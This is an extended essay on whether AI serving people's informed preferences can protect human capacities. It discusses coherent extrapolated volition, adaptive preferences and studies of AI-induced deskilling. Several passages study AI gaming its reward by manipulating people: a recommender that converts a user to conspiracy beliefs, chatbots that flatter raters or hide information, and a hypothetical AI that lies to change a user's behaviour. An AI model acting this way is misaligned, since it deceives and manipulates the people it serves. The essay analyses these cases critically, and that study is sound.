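Nebel accepts the reversal test as a fallible guide but argues that some people who seem to fail it are being reasonable. Suppose a critic of cognitive enhancement has no arguments left about evolution, transition costs or risk. She can still say that either raising or lowering intelligence would damage valuable things that exist now, such as a culture's ways of life. If Cohen is right that losing an existing good is worse than failing to gain an equal one, she has a reason to prefer the present level even if it isn't the best. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater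 intelligence might outweigh that reason.

The critic has to name something valuable. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road. The genie would supply the new signs and give every driver new habits, so the switch would take no money or effort. Many people would see no reason to refuse just because the British drive on the left now. Nebel also warns that people can use Cohen's principle to rationalise a dislike of change, and he thinks injustice and harm usually matter more than preservation.

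Nebel doubts that fuller information would rid people of status quo bias, since experimenters have found it even when the people choosing seemed to know everything relevant about their options. If he is right, then under the preference-based view, an AI that followed people's informed preferences would still protect much of what exists, because people would go on preferring it.

### A better memory and a permanent simulation

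Suppose a safe drug would improve everyone's long-term memory by a tenth. Hardly anyone would want a drug that made it a tenth worse, so an opponent has to explain why we now remember about the right amount. She might say that people get over quarrels partly because they forget the details. That worry is reasonable, and researchers could investigate it before the drug went on sale, along with any hidden harm like the one in the mice. If they found nothing serious, she would have few objections left. In the double test, she would have to favour poisoning the water to keep people forgetful. Nebel's reply doesn't help her much either, because it is hard to name a valuable thing that a slightly better memory would destroy.

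The simulation is harder to test, because it isn't obvious which trait to raise and lower. If the trait is contentment, the critics seem to fail the test, since they don't want people to be less content. But they can agree that more contentment would be good and object to how the voters plan to get it. If the trait is the share of their lives that people spend in artificial worlds, many critics would be happy to see it fall, so they pass the test, as Sandel does. Bostrom and Ord also say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Someone can think that two hours a day in a simulation is better than none or twenty-four without claiming that the present average is exactly right.

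In a more revealing version of the water-supply story, ash from a volcano makes life outside miserable, and the community moves into the simulation to stay as content as it was before. Years later the sky clears. If the members stay, they will be more content than they ever were outside, because they will no longer be worrying about the ash. They could go home without anyone having to poison them, and many people would think they should, even if they would be less content there. Anyone who thinks they should stay has a good reason to support the original vote, when there was no volcano. The test therefore shows that critics of the simulation value something about life outside more than the extra contentment, not that they are biased.

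### A presumption that people can rebut

An AI that accepted these arguments would presume that existing capacities and practices are worth keeping. It would ask what a capacity does before helping to remove it, and expect a better reason when the loss would be large or permanent. Good evidence could override the presumption, as it could for the memory drug. The need to relieve severe suffering could too, so nobody needs to hesitate over a cure for dementia.

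In the simulation case, the presumption supports a trial. The voters could go in for a year and come out knowing much more about what they would be giving up. The presumption also favours leaving their houses standing in the meantime. But if they had lived both ways for a long time and still wanted to move for good, the argument from caution would have little force. Cohen's reason to keep their old way of life would still be one consideration, but they would already have weighed it, and it wouldn't by itself entitle an AI to stop them.

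Over time, the presumption also comes to favor whatever replaced the original. Nebel notes that someone with Cohen's outlook may prefer one thing while it exists and prefer its replacement once that exists instead, without contradicting herself, because she judges the options from whichever one she starts with. After thirty years in the simulation, the members would have friendships and customs that began there, and Cohen's principle would give them a reason to stay. The argument can therefore protect something only before it is completely lost.

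For the same reason, gradual change is safer only if somebody is paying attention to it. A slow change gives people time to discover what a capacity was for and to turn back while they still can. The letter writer had years to turn back, but she never noticed the change.

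## How far preferences alone can protect human capacities

If the letter writer's AI had told her after six months that she hadn't written a full message of her own since the spring, she might have asked it to leave her the letters that mattered most. The AI would have protected her ability to write by finding out what she wanted once she knew the facts, without any theory of human nature or dignity. Defenders of the preference-based view hope this works in general.

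The economist John Harsanyi put the view clearly in 1977. He held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be what that person wants. He didn't mean every passing want. He meant informed preferences, formed in a good frame of mind for choosing. A developer could argue from there as follows:

1. People disagree about which lives are good, including people who have thought about it carefully.
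2. Nobody has a way of settling these disagreements that everyone affected could accept.
3. Most adults know more about their own lives than a developer does, and have more at stake in them.
4. So an AI will impose less on people, and make fewer bad mistakes, if it serves what they want than if it serves a developer's list of goods.
5. When people want something because of a mistake, the AI can correct for the mistake and still do without a list.

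The first four claims are strong. Kass, Hurka and Nussbaum each said which human goods matter, and their answers differ a good deal. A preference-based AI would also have sided with Manuel Wackenheim, who knew better than any mayor what his job meant to him. The fifth is harder to assess, because preferences can be corrected in several ways, and the more ambitious corrections require more judgment from whoever designs them.

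### Stated, informed and second-order preferences

An AI that followed stated preferences would write the letters, design the edit and run the simulation. It would protect only the people who said no, such as community members who didn't want to move.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) uses an example to show why doing what people ask often isn't enough to help them. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's request is his decision, and what he would ask for if he knew better is his volition.

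The letter writer may be in Fred's position. She wants good messages and probably also wants to stay able to write them, but she doesn't know that she is giving up that ability to get the messages. An AI that served her informed preference would have to tell her. If she replied that she had never liked writing and was glad to be rid of it, the AI would keep writing for her.

The parents in the grief case may also be asking for an edit that wouldn't give them what they want. If love and grief are inseparable, removing their children's capacity for grief would also remove their capacity for love. Nobody knows whether they are inseparable, so the AI can only report the uncertainty. It also has to consider the children, whose informed preferences may depend on what the parents decide. With or without the edit, the children might be glad of their parents' choice.

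The voters in the simulation case already know the facts, but arguably nobody knows what such a life is like before living it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that people can't know what some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are like until they have them, and that these experiences also change what people care about. If she is right, more reading won't give the voters a fully informed preference, and by the time they learn what the life is like, they may want different things.

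People also have preferences about their own preferences, called second-order preferences. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will popularized this idea with the example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. The man who asked his assistant to block short videos is a milder case. A second-order preference could protect the letter writer even if she finds writing tedious, because she may want to be the kind of friend who writes anyway.

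But upbringing can shape second-order preferences too. A woman whose parents taught her that ambition is unattractive may wish she didn't want a career. An AI that always sided with second-order preferences would help her suppress her ambition. Gary Watson argued against Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire gains no special authority by being about another desire. Second-order preferences won't necessarily keep the voters out of the simulation either, since the voters may be happy to be people who want contentment.

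### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's own proposal combines these corrections and takes them much further. He argued that if somebody learned to make a superintelligent AI reliably do anything, it should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". The AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. In his later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, it should prevent an AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would agree that they don't want that. It should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people might never agree about them.

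In 2004 Yudkowsky gave several reasons for not writing today's values directly into the AI. The designers might be wrong, as many people were about racial segregation within living memory. A short list of principles would leave out most of what people care about, and a powerful AI might sacrifice everything that wasn't on it. He mentioned Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots keep people safe by taking away their freedom. He also thought programmers had no right to decide for everybody else, and that trying to would give other people a reason to fight over the AI. As a test, he asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He wouldn't want them to write in their own values, so he thought he shouldn't do so either.

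He refused to include a bill of rights for the same reason. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, though he guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would supply a better version.

These are good reasons not to build Kass's list into a system that nobody can later correct, but they are much weaker objections to a list that a developer can amend. Nussbaum, for example, expected people to keep arguing about her list.

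Whether Yudkowsky's procedure would protect grief depends on what people would think after a great deal of reflection, which nobody can now work out. He at first included a rule that would have helped, under which the AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Our wiser selves could then easily stop us from doing something we would regret. But he revised the essay before publishing it, and by then he thought such rules mostly belonged to the world humanity might choose. He thought the AI's starting design should include them only if they didn't make the design too hard to change.

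Yudkowsky's remarks about infants are directly relevant to the grief case. A six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary human adult, so an AI that extrapolated only what is in the infant's mind might turn the child into something very strange. Yudkowsky thought that allowing this would be "following philosophy off a cliff", and he expected most people's extrapolated wishes to rule it out. His view is close to Thompson's idea that a human infant is already on its way to a particular kind of adulthood. But Yudkowsky wouldn't make it a rule that infants must develop that way. If most people, after reflection, thought it was fine to send infants in another direction, his AI would accept that.

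The simulation case raises a similar problem. In the later account, Yudkowsky explains that an AI can't simply predict what people will want in a thousand years and give them that, because by then they might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while altering their own brains. He would therefore count changes that come from learning facts, considering arguments or understanding oneself better, and exclude this kind of accident. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which changes to count, and he concedes that even terms such as "know more" are value-laden.

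Yudkowsky has had reservations about the proposal almost from the start. In the 2004 essay he remarked that it was "already obsolete", because within two days he had decided that it confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live. He kept the central idea and still presents it as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence that one fully trusts. But he advises against trying it with a first superintelligent AI, which he thinks should perform some limited task. In a 2023 note he adds that it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans", meaning people with ordinary human intelligence, even if they had a long time to deliberate. He was responding to Thomas Cederborg, who had found a flaw in one method of combining people's wishes. If the method gives everyone a small chance of becoming dictator, and one person in a hundred sincerely wants to create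 a hell for the rest, that one per cent can extract almost anything in exchange for not doing so.

### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences. He argued that people sometimes stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. Elster thought the fault lay in how the preference arose. That would suit the preference-based view, because an AI could discount such preferences without deciding what people ought to want.

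The letter writer doesn't fit Elster's account at first, because she can write and prefers not to. Some years later a friend's husband dies, and she tries to write to her and can't. If she then decides that personal letters of sympathy were always rather self-indulgent, she is doing what the fox did. An AI using Elster's account would distrust this later opinion, but would have had no reason to question the requests that led to it.

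Nussbaum raised a different objection in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Many children want to fly like birds. They drop the wish when they find they can't, usually without thinking about it, and are probably better off. She compares them with malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and expressed no anger about it until a government programme told them about their situation. Both groups adjusted to what they could get. She thinks that to explain why only the women's adjustment is a problem, we have to say that food and clean water matter in a way that flying doesn't.

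Serene Khader reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person examined it and lived in better conditions. She denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. A woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more may be making a shrewd bargain to keep his support. Khader therefore wants development workers to talk with people about what they need rather than assume they can't judge for themselves.

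Part of Khader's definition suggests a test that an AI could use without a full account of flourishing. The AI could help the letter writer to write for a few months, until she could write reasonably well again, and then ask her which life she preferred. Mill recommended something like this when he said that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. The test works well if people who have tried both lives give the same answer regardless of which one they lived most recently.

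### The experience machine

A thought experiment very like the simulation case gives some evidence that people want more than experiences. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether his readers would plug into a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected people to refuse because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

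If he was right, the preference-based view protects more than its critics sometimes suggest. An AI that gave people what they wanted would have to give them real friends, because they want real friends. Only hedonists, who think that all that matters to us is how our lives feel, would have to recommend the machine.

In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking American students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay, and half did so even when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In another version, he said only that real life was quite unlike the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay.

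In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers asked students a version of Nozick's question, and 84 per cent refused to plug in. He also asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in the real world, and who had enjoyed himself more in the machine. Neither life was the status quo for the stranger, and 55 per cent thought he should choose the machine. The two scenarios differed in other ways too, and people may be more cautious about their own lives than about a stranger's. The exact percentages also matter little, because the students were answering questions about machines that don't exist. But the two results make it hard to believe that most people refuse Nozick's machine only because they value reality, and some of them are probably just attached to the life they have.

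That attachment may be reasonable, as Cohen thought, but it makes the preference-based view unstable in the simulation case. If an AI asked a typical group of people before they went in, most might want to stay out. If it asked the same people after several years inside, perhaps half would want to remain. They would know the relevant facts both times. An AI with no standard beyond people's preferences would have to respect whichever answer it got, and it could get the second one by moving people in before asking them.

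### When the AI changes what people want

Developers rarely set out to change what users want, but many training methods ignore the possibility that a system will do so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual methods train a system on judgments people gave at one time. The system then keeps pursuing a "static snapshot of preferences" while its users change, partly because of the system.

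In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model people whose preferences can change. Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function, R, to score whatever the system does. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's state of mind, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The AI's actions can change θ, so a developer has to decide which state of mind to use to score those actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

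Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would score the first exposure at −100, but it would make him a believer, and he would then score each later exposure at +100. A system that maximises the total of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if the interaction lasts more than two steps. They think recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time work roughly like this.

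In the letters case, suppose an AI can either leave a woman skilled at writing to her friends or change her into someone who prefers to be comfortable and let the AI write. She now rates being skilled at 8 and being comfortable at 3. After the change, she would rate them at 5 and 10. Suppose the change takes a month, and she rates that month by her current preferences.

| Whose ratings count | If the AI changes her | If it leaves her alone | Better score |
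|---|---|---|---|
| The self she ends up with | 10 | 8 | Changing her |
| Her current self | 3 | 8 | Leaving her alone |
| Each self at the time, over three months | 3 + 10 + 10 = 23 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | Leaving her alone |
| Each self at the time, over four months | 3 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 33 | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 32 | Changing her |

If an AI judges its success by how satisfied a person is in the end, it has a reason to change her, and she will thank it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to common methods of training chatbots, in which people read a finished answer and then rate it. A chatbot trained this way can get higher ratings by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

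Going by her current self seems much safer in her case than it does in education. A teenager might rate an evening of video games at 8 and an evening of string quartets at 3. After several years of music lessons, he might rate them at 5 and 10. These numbers are the same as the letter writer's, so an AI that went by current ratings would have to leave him to his games. Most people would think the lessons had done him good, but an AI that had only the numbers couldn't distinguish his case from hers. Carroll and colleagues observe the same thing about Bob, whose story can be changed to make the AI's influence look desirable while the mathematics stays the same.

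Judging an AI's influence by a person's current preferences doesn't reliably prevent bad influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

They compare eight standards. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. This would probably protect the letter writer, who would have gone on writing, but it would also limit a girl with no school nearby to whatever she would have wanted without a teacher. Another standard forbids the AI to alter how preferences develop at all, which leaves it with nothing to do in most of their examples. A third trains the system to look only one step ahead, which doesn't stop it from offering clickbait. They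 class coherent extrapolated volition with the standards that pick one state of mind as the correct one, and they point out that somebody has to choose which one.

The most careful standard, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, lets an AI act only if every self the person could become would be at least as well off, by its own ratings, as if the AI had done nothing. The letter writer's current self would object to the change, since 3 is less than 8, so the AI would leave her alone. It would leave the teenager alone too. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very simple and can show only that a standard sometimes fails, not how often. The researchers are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count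 when someone changes.

### Looking behind preferences

People can often tell the music lessons from the loss of letter writing because they know things the ratings leave out, such as why the teenager came to like quartets and what the letter writer can no longer do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think alignment research should look at this kind of information. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often while deciding. The letter writer asks for a message because she is tired and cares about her friend, and an AI that records only the request misses both reasons. A numerical score works well enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality, but it is a bad summary of everything someone cares about over many years.

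The proposed role-based norms would be ones that the people affected had agreed on. Such norms could protect the letter writer, depending on the role. A good tutor has a duty to keep students in practice, while a good secretary drafts whatever the boss wants and has no such duty. An AI assistant could follow either model, so people negotiating its norms would have to ask how much it matters that users can still write for themselves. The negotiation is a reasonable place for that question, but the proposal itself doesn't answer it.

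Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, distrust norms set by negotiation. They argue that even sincere and widely shared preferences often damage societies, and that if enough negotiators accept bribery, for instance, the agreed norms may too. They want every AI system to aim at competence while meeting fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond these standards, users and cultures could differ freely. They think the standards match what people hope for from AI when they reflect on it, even though the same people often reward flattery in the moment.

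Kazeev and Phan's honesty requirement forbids an AI to protect people by lying to them, however much good the lie would do. Without it, an AI trained only to produce good outcomes might learn that lying works. It could tell the letter writer that her friends had complained about her messages, so that she would start writing again. But none of their minimum requirements protects a human capacity. They measure competence by the user's own goal, so an AI could write excellent letters for her for decades, answer truthfully whenever she asked about her skills, and still meet every requirement.

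Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, deal more directly with what the AI does to the person. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to someone's identity, and general values. They accept that AI will influence all of these, and they propose five limits on how:

- It shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers, for example by feeding a want that undermines a commitment.
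- The person should still endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- The AI shouldn't increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The most useful constraint for the letters case is Kanwal and Tran's limit on how far preferences may move, which sets one maximum for each step and another for the total. A slow drift like the one that led to her loss could stay under the per-step maximum for years and still exceed the total. By contrast, requiring her to endorse the outcome in retrospect does little for her, because by then she is comfortable and rates her new life at 10.

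Much then depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran think should vary with context. In some settings it might be minimal interference by the AI, while in education it might be what a human tutor would do. If the first baseline applies to letters and the second to lessons, an AI is allowed to teach the teenager to love quartets but not to make the letter writer forget how to write, which seems right. But the limits reach this result only because somebody has already decided that a tutor's kind of influence is good. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits embody normative choices, and that a baseline of no interference is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also say that the AI should ultimately promote "objective dimensions of human flourishing" alongside satisfied preferences.

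### Can a fair process replace a list?

Someone who still hopes to avoid such judgments could try a standard based only on how a change happens. A change in someone's preferences would be legitimate if she knew it was under way, nobody deceived or pressured her, she could have refused, and she can later compare the two ways of living and go back. A music student who signs up for lessons usually meets this standard, but the letter writer doesn't because she never knew her preferences were changing.

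This is probably the best that the preference-based view can do, and it is quite good. The AI would tell the letter writer what she was losing while she could still recover it, and then do as she asked. It would let the voters enter the simulation with their memories and judgment intact and a way to leave. This approach doesn't require anyone to believe that letters or reality are valuable in themselves.

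Preferences can protect people only if they keep the ability to notice a change, imagine the alternative, weigh the two and act on the result. If an AI let people give up these abilities whenever they asked, the safeguard would fail as soon as someone did so, because that person could no longer tell whether it had been a mistake. If the AI refused, it would be acting on a view about what people should be able to do. That view would be limited to roughly what Nussbaum calls practical reason, and people with very different ideals could accept it because they need these abilities to pursue any ideal. But some people would reject it, including voters who wanted the AI to remove all memory of the outside world so that they could never be homesick.

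The standard also protects the capacity for grief, though less than Kass would want. Children who have never been able to grieve can't compare the two ways of living, so the parents should wait and let them decide as adults. But suppose doctors could restore the capacity at any time with a single injection, and the children would learn this at eighteen. They could then try grief and give it up again if they didn't like it. A fair process would permit that edit, and anyone who still thought the AI should refuse would have to argue that there is something wrong with a childhood in which nobody can mourn.

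## Do people choose AI help that weakens them?

An AI that follows informed preferences can protect people who notice what they are losing, or who would object if someone told them. The letter writer, who never noticed, is an invented example. Since 2025, researchers have looked for people like her in records of real chatbot conversations. Other researchers have let people work with an AI, then taken it away and tested what they could still do.

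### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in about a week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain were themselves at Anthropic. They and their co-authors call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these:

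- **Reality distortion potential:** the AI may leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to the AI, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over actions or decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write after a quarrel.

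Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover good values for themselves, so they don't want an AI to teach those values. But they don't simply defer to what people want to hear. They count a man as disempowered if Claude falsely tells him he is a prophet, even if he is delighted to hear it. This fits the view that an AI should serve people's informed preferences rather than their stated ones.

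Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, over 95 per cent of their ratings came within one level of a human's. That still allows a good deal of disagreement, so the rates are approximate. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

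Some of these conversations resemble the letters case. In one group, users had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and advise them on how many hours to wait before replying. This went on for 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The users made few or no changes to the texts and came straight back for the next one. Elsewhere, about fifty users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and many soon regretted it. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". By contrast, most users who had come to believe in conspiracies with Claude's encouragement kept believing in them.

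Overall, 0.018 per cent of conversations contained signs that a user had acted against their own values, and 0.048 per cent contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may tell a friend rather than the chatbot.

### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average.

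The pattern changed when harm seemed to have already happened. Users still gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief, but they gave well below-average ratings to those in which they had apparently acted, or judged someone, against their own values. The method partly explains the low ratings, since regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. Still, a defender of informed preferences would expect these results. People liked the help until they saw its effects, and those who had adopted a false belief could not tell that it was false.

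The ratings don't show that people want to be disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and a user in distress may have liked Claude's patience rather than its verdict on her husband. Nobody knows how she would have rated a reply that left the judgment to her. People who rate conversations may also not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the ratings reflect a weakness of short-term feedback or a lasting human wish to defer to others.

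The ratings matter because developers train chatbots on this sort of feedback, often through a preference model, a program trained on human judgments to predict which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from an AI, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share among the selected replies should have grown with batch size, but it hardly changed in either direction.

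So this preference model wouldn't have made Claude much worse, but it wouldn't have corrected the problem. A company that trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might do worse. The test was also somewhat noisy, because the AI grading the replies sometimes treated the same advice differently depending on whether it came with a phrase such as "but you know best". Such phrases don't do much to help people think for themselves.

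### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Sharma and colleagues recorded what people did with an AI, which doesn't show what they could have done without one. The best-known evidence on unaided ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, on days without the AI, they did so in 22.4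 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This study followed doctors through their ordinary work and measured something that matters to patients. But a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the AI was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, mentions other possible explanations, such as the season or a change in the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have been missing the less dangerous growths.

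A later trial in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 31.9 per cent of procedures before the AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26 and 29 per cent.

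The two results can both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, because the AI hadn't improved their detection rate and they may never have relied on it. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, lasted three years and found that unaided detection held up after AI arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on it, calls this "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

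### Learning with an AI at hand

The endoscopists already had their skill, but people who start using AI before they learn a skill may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

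The programmers who had the assistant scored 17 per cent lower, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. That is fairly large for an experiment of this kind, although with so few people the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to it. The gap was widest in debugging, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

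Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who left all the coding to it finished first and averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took about two and a half minutes longer and averaged 65 per cent. The programmers chose their own approaches, so the gap in scores may reflect differences in curiosity or ability.

Shen and Tamkin's early trials contain more direct evidence about choice. In the first, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, about 25 per cent did. They were paid online workers with little reason to care about the library, but the number who broke an explicit rule to get help is still striking.

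*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Some participants had access to GPT-5 while they worked on fractions or reading questions, and others had no AI. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final questions, which participants could skip.

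| Final questions, without AI | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve basic problems, but weak participants with an AI could get past that check by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping there was also small enough to be due to chance.

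Missed practice could explain most of the gap in correct answers, since people don't forget how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just done eleven or twelve fraction problems by themselves, while most of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for the answers. The skipping is more worrying, because someone who gets used to giving up may do so in many areas of life. But Liu and colleagues tested people only once, minutes after removing the AI, so the effect may have worn off within hours. The participants' choices were also sensible given what they knew, because they were paid the same whether or not they learned anything and nobody had told them the AI would be taken away.

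*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse after the help was removed, though some of them may have asked because they were already struggling.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Programmers practise and compete on this website with no enforced limit on AI. Users whose practice records showed more of a pattern associated with AI tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of two major contests that test people without AI. The study explains this exception mainly by selection: such contests admit people who used AI to support their practice and turn away those who used it to avoid practising. Because users chose how they practised, the records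 can't show how much of the difference AI caused.

### Hints instead of answers

Most of these assistants were built to finish tasks, whereas a tutor is supposed to leave the student able to do more alone. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made high-school students worse at maths once they lost access to it. A version designed to guide their learning reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. They also cite a trial in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework showed a lasting drop in performance, so the effect of longer use may last beyond a single session.

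The second fractions experiment also suggests that the kind of help matters. People who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final questions, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent. Because people chose how to use the AI, the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups, although they had done about equally well on the test beforehand. Those who asked for hints did no better than people who never had the AI, so using it for hints seems to have neither harmed nor improved their performance.

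### When a lost skill matters

Together, the experiments show fairly clearly that people who let an AI do a task learn less from the task, at least in the short run. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have is weaker. Whether either effect harms people depends on what the skill was for, so neither finding shows harm.

Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't consider her disempowered, because she can still get where she wants to go. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on her values. Someone can also be disempowered without losing a skill. A busy woman might have an AI write her public comment on a plan to clear a forest, even though she could write a better one herself. If the comment doesn't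 reflect what she thinks, her action doesn't express her values.

GPS is a good example, though GPS can fail. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching navigation by the stars but brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on GPS. That is a good reason for a navy to keep some of its officers trained in the skill, but it hardly applies to someone driving to the shops.

The colonoscopy results need the same kind of judgment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points while it was in use. If unaided detection falls by six points, patients may still be better off in a hospital where the AI always works, but they may be worse off in one that often has to do without it.

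The programmers' weakness in debugging is more serious than the sailor's ignorance of the stars, because people need to debug to check what an AI has written. Someone who can't do that has to accept whatever the AI gives her, so she has lost some of her agency, meaning her ability to decide what she wants and bring it about. A habit of giving up would damage agency even more widely, if it lasted.

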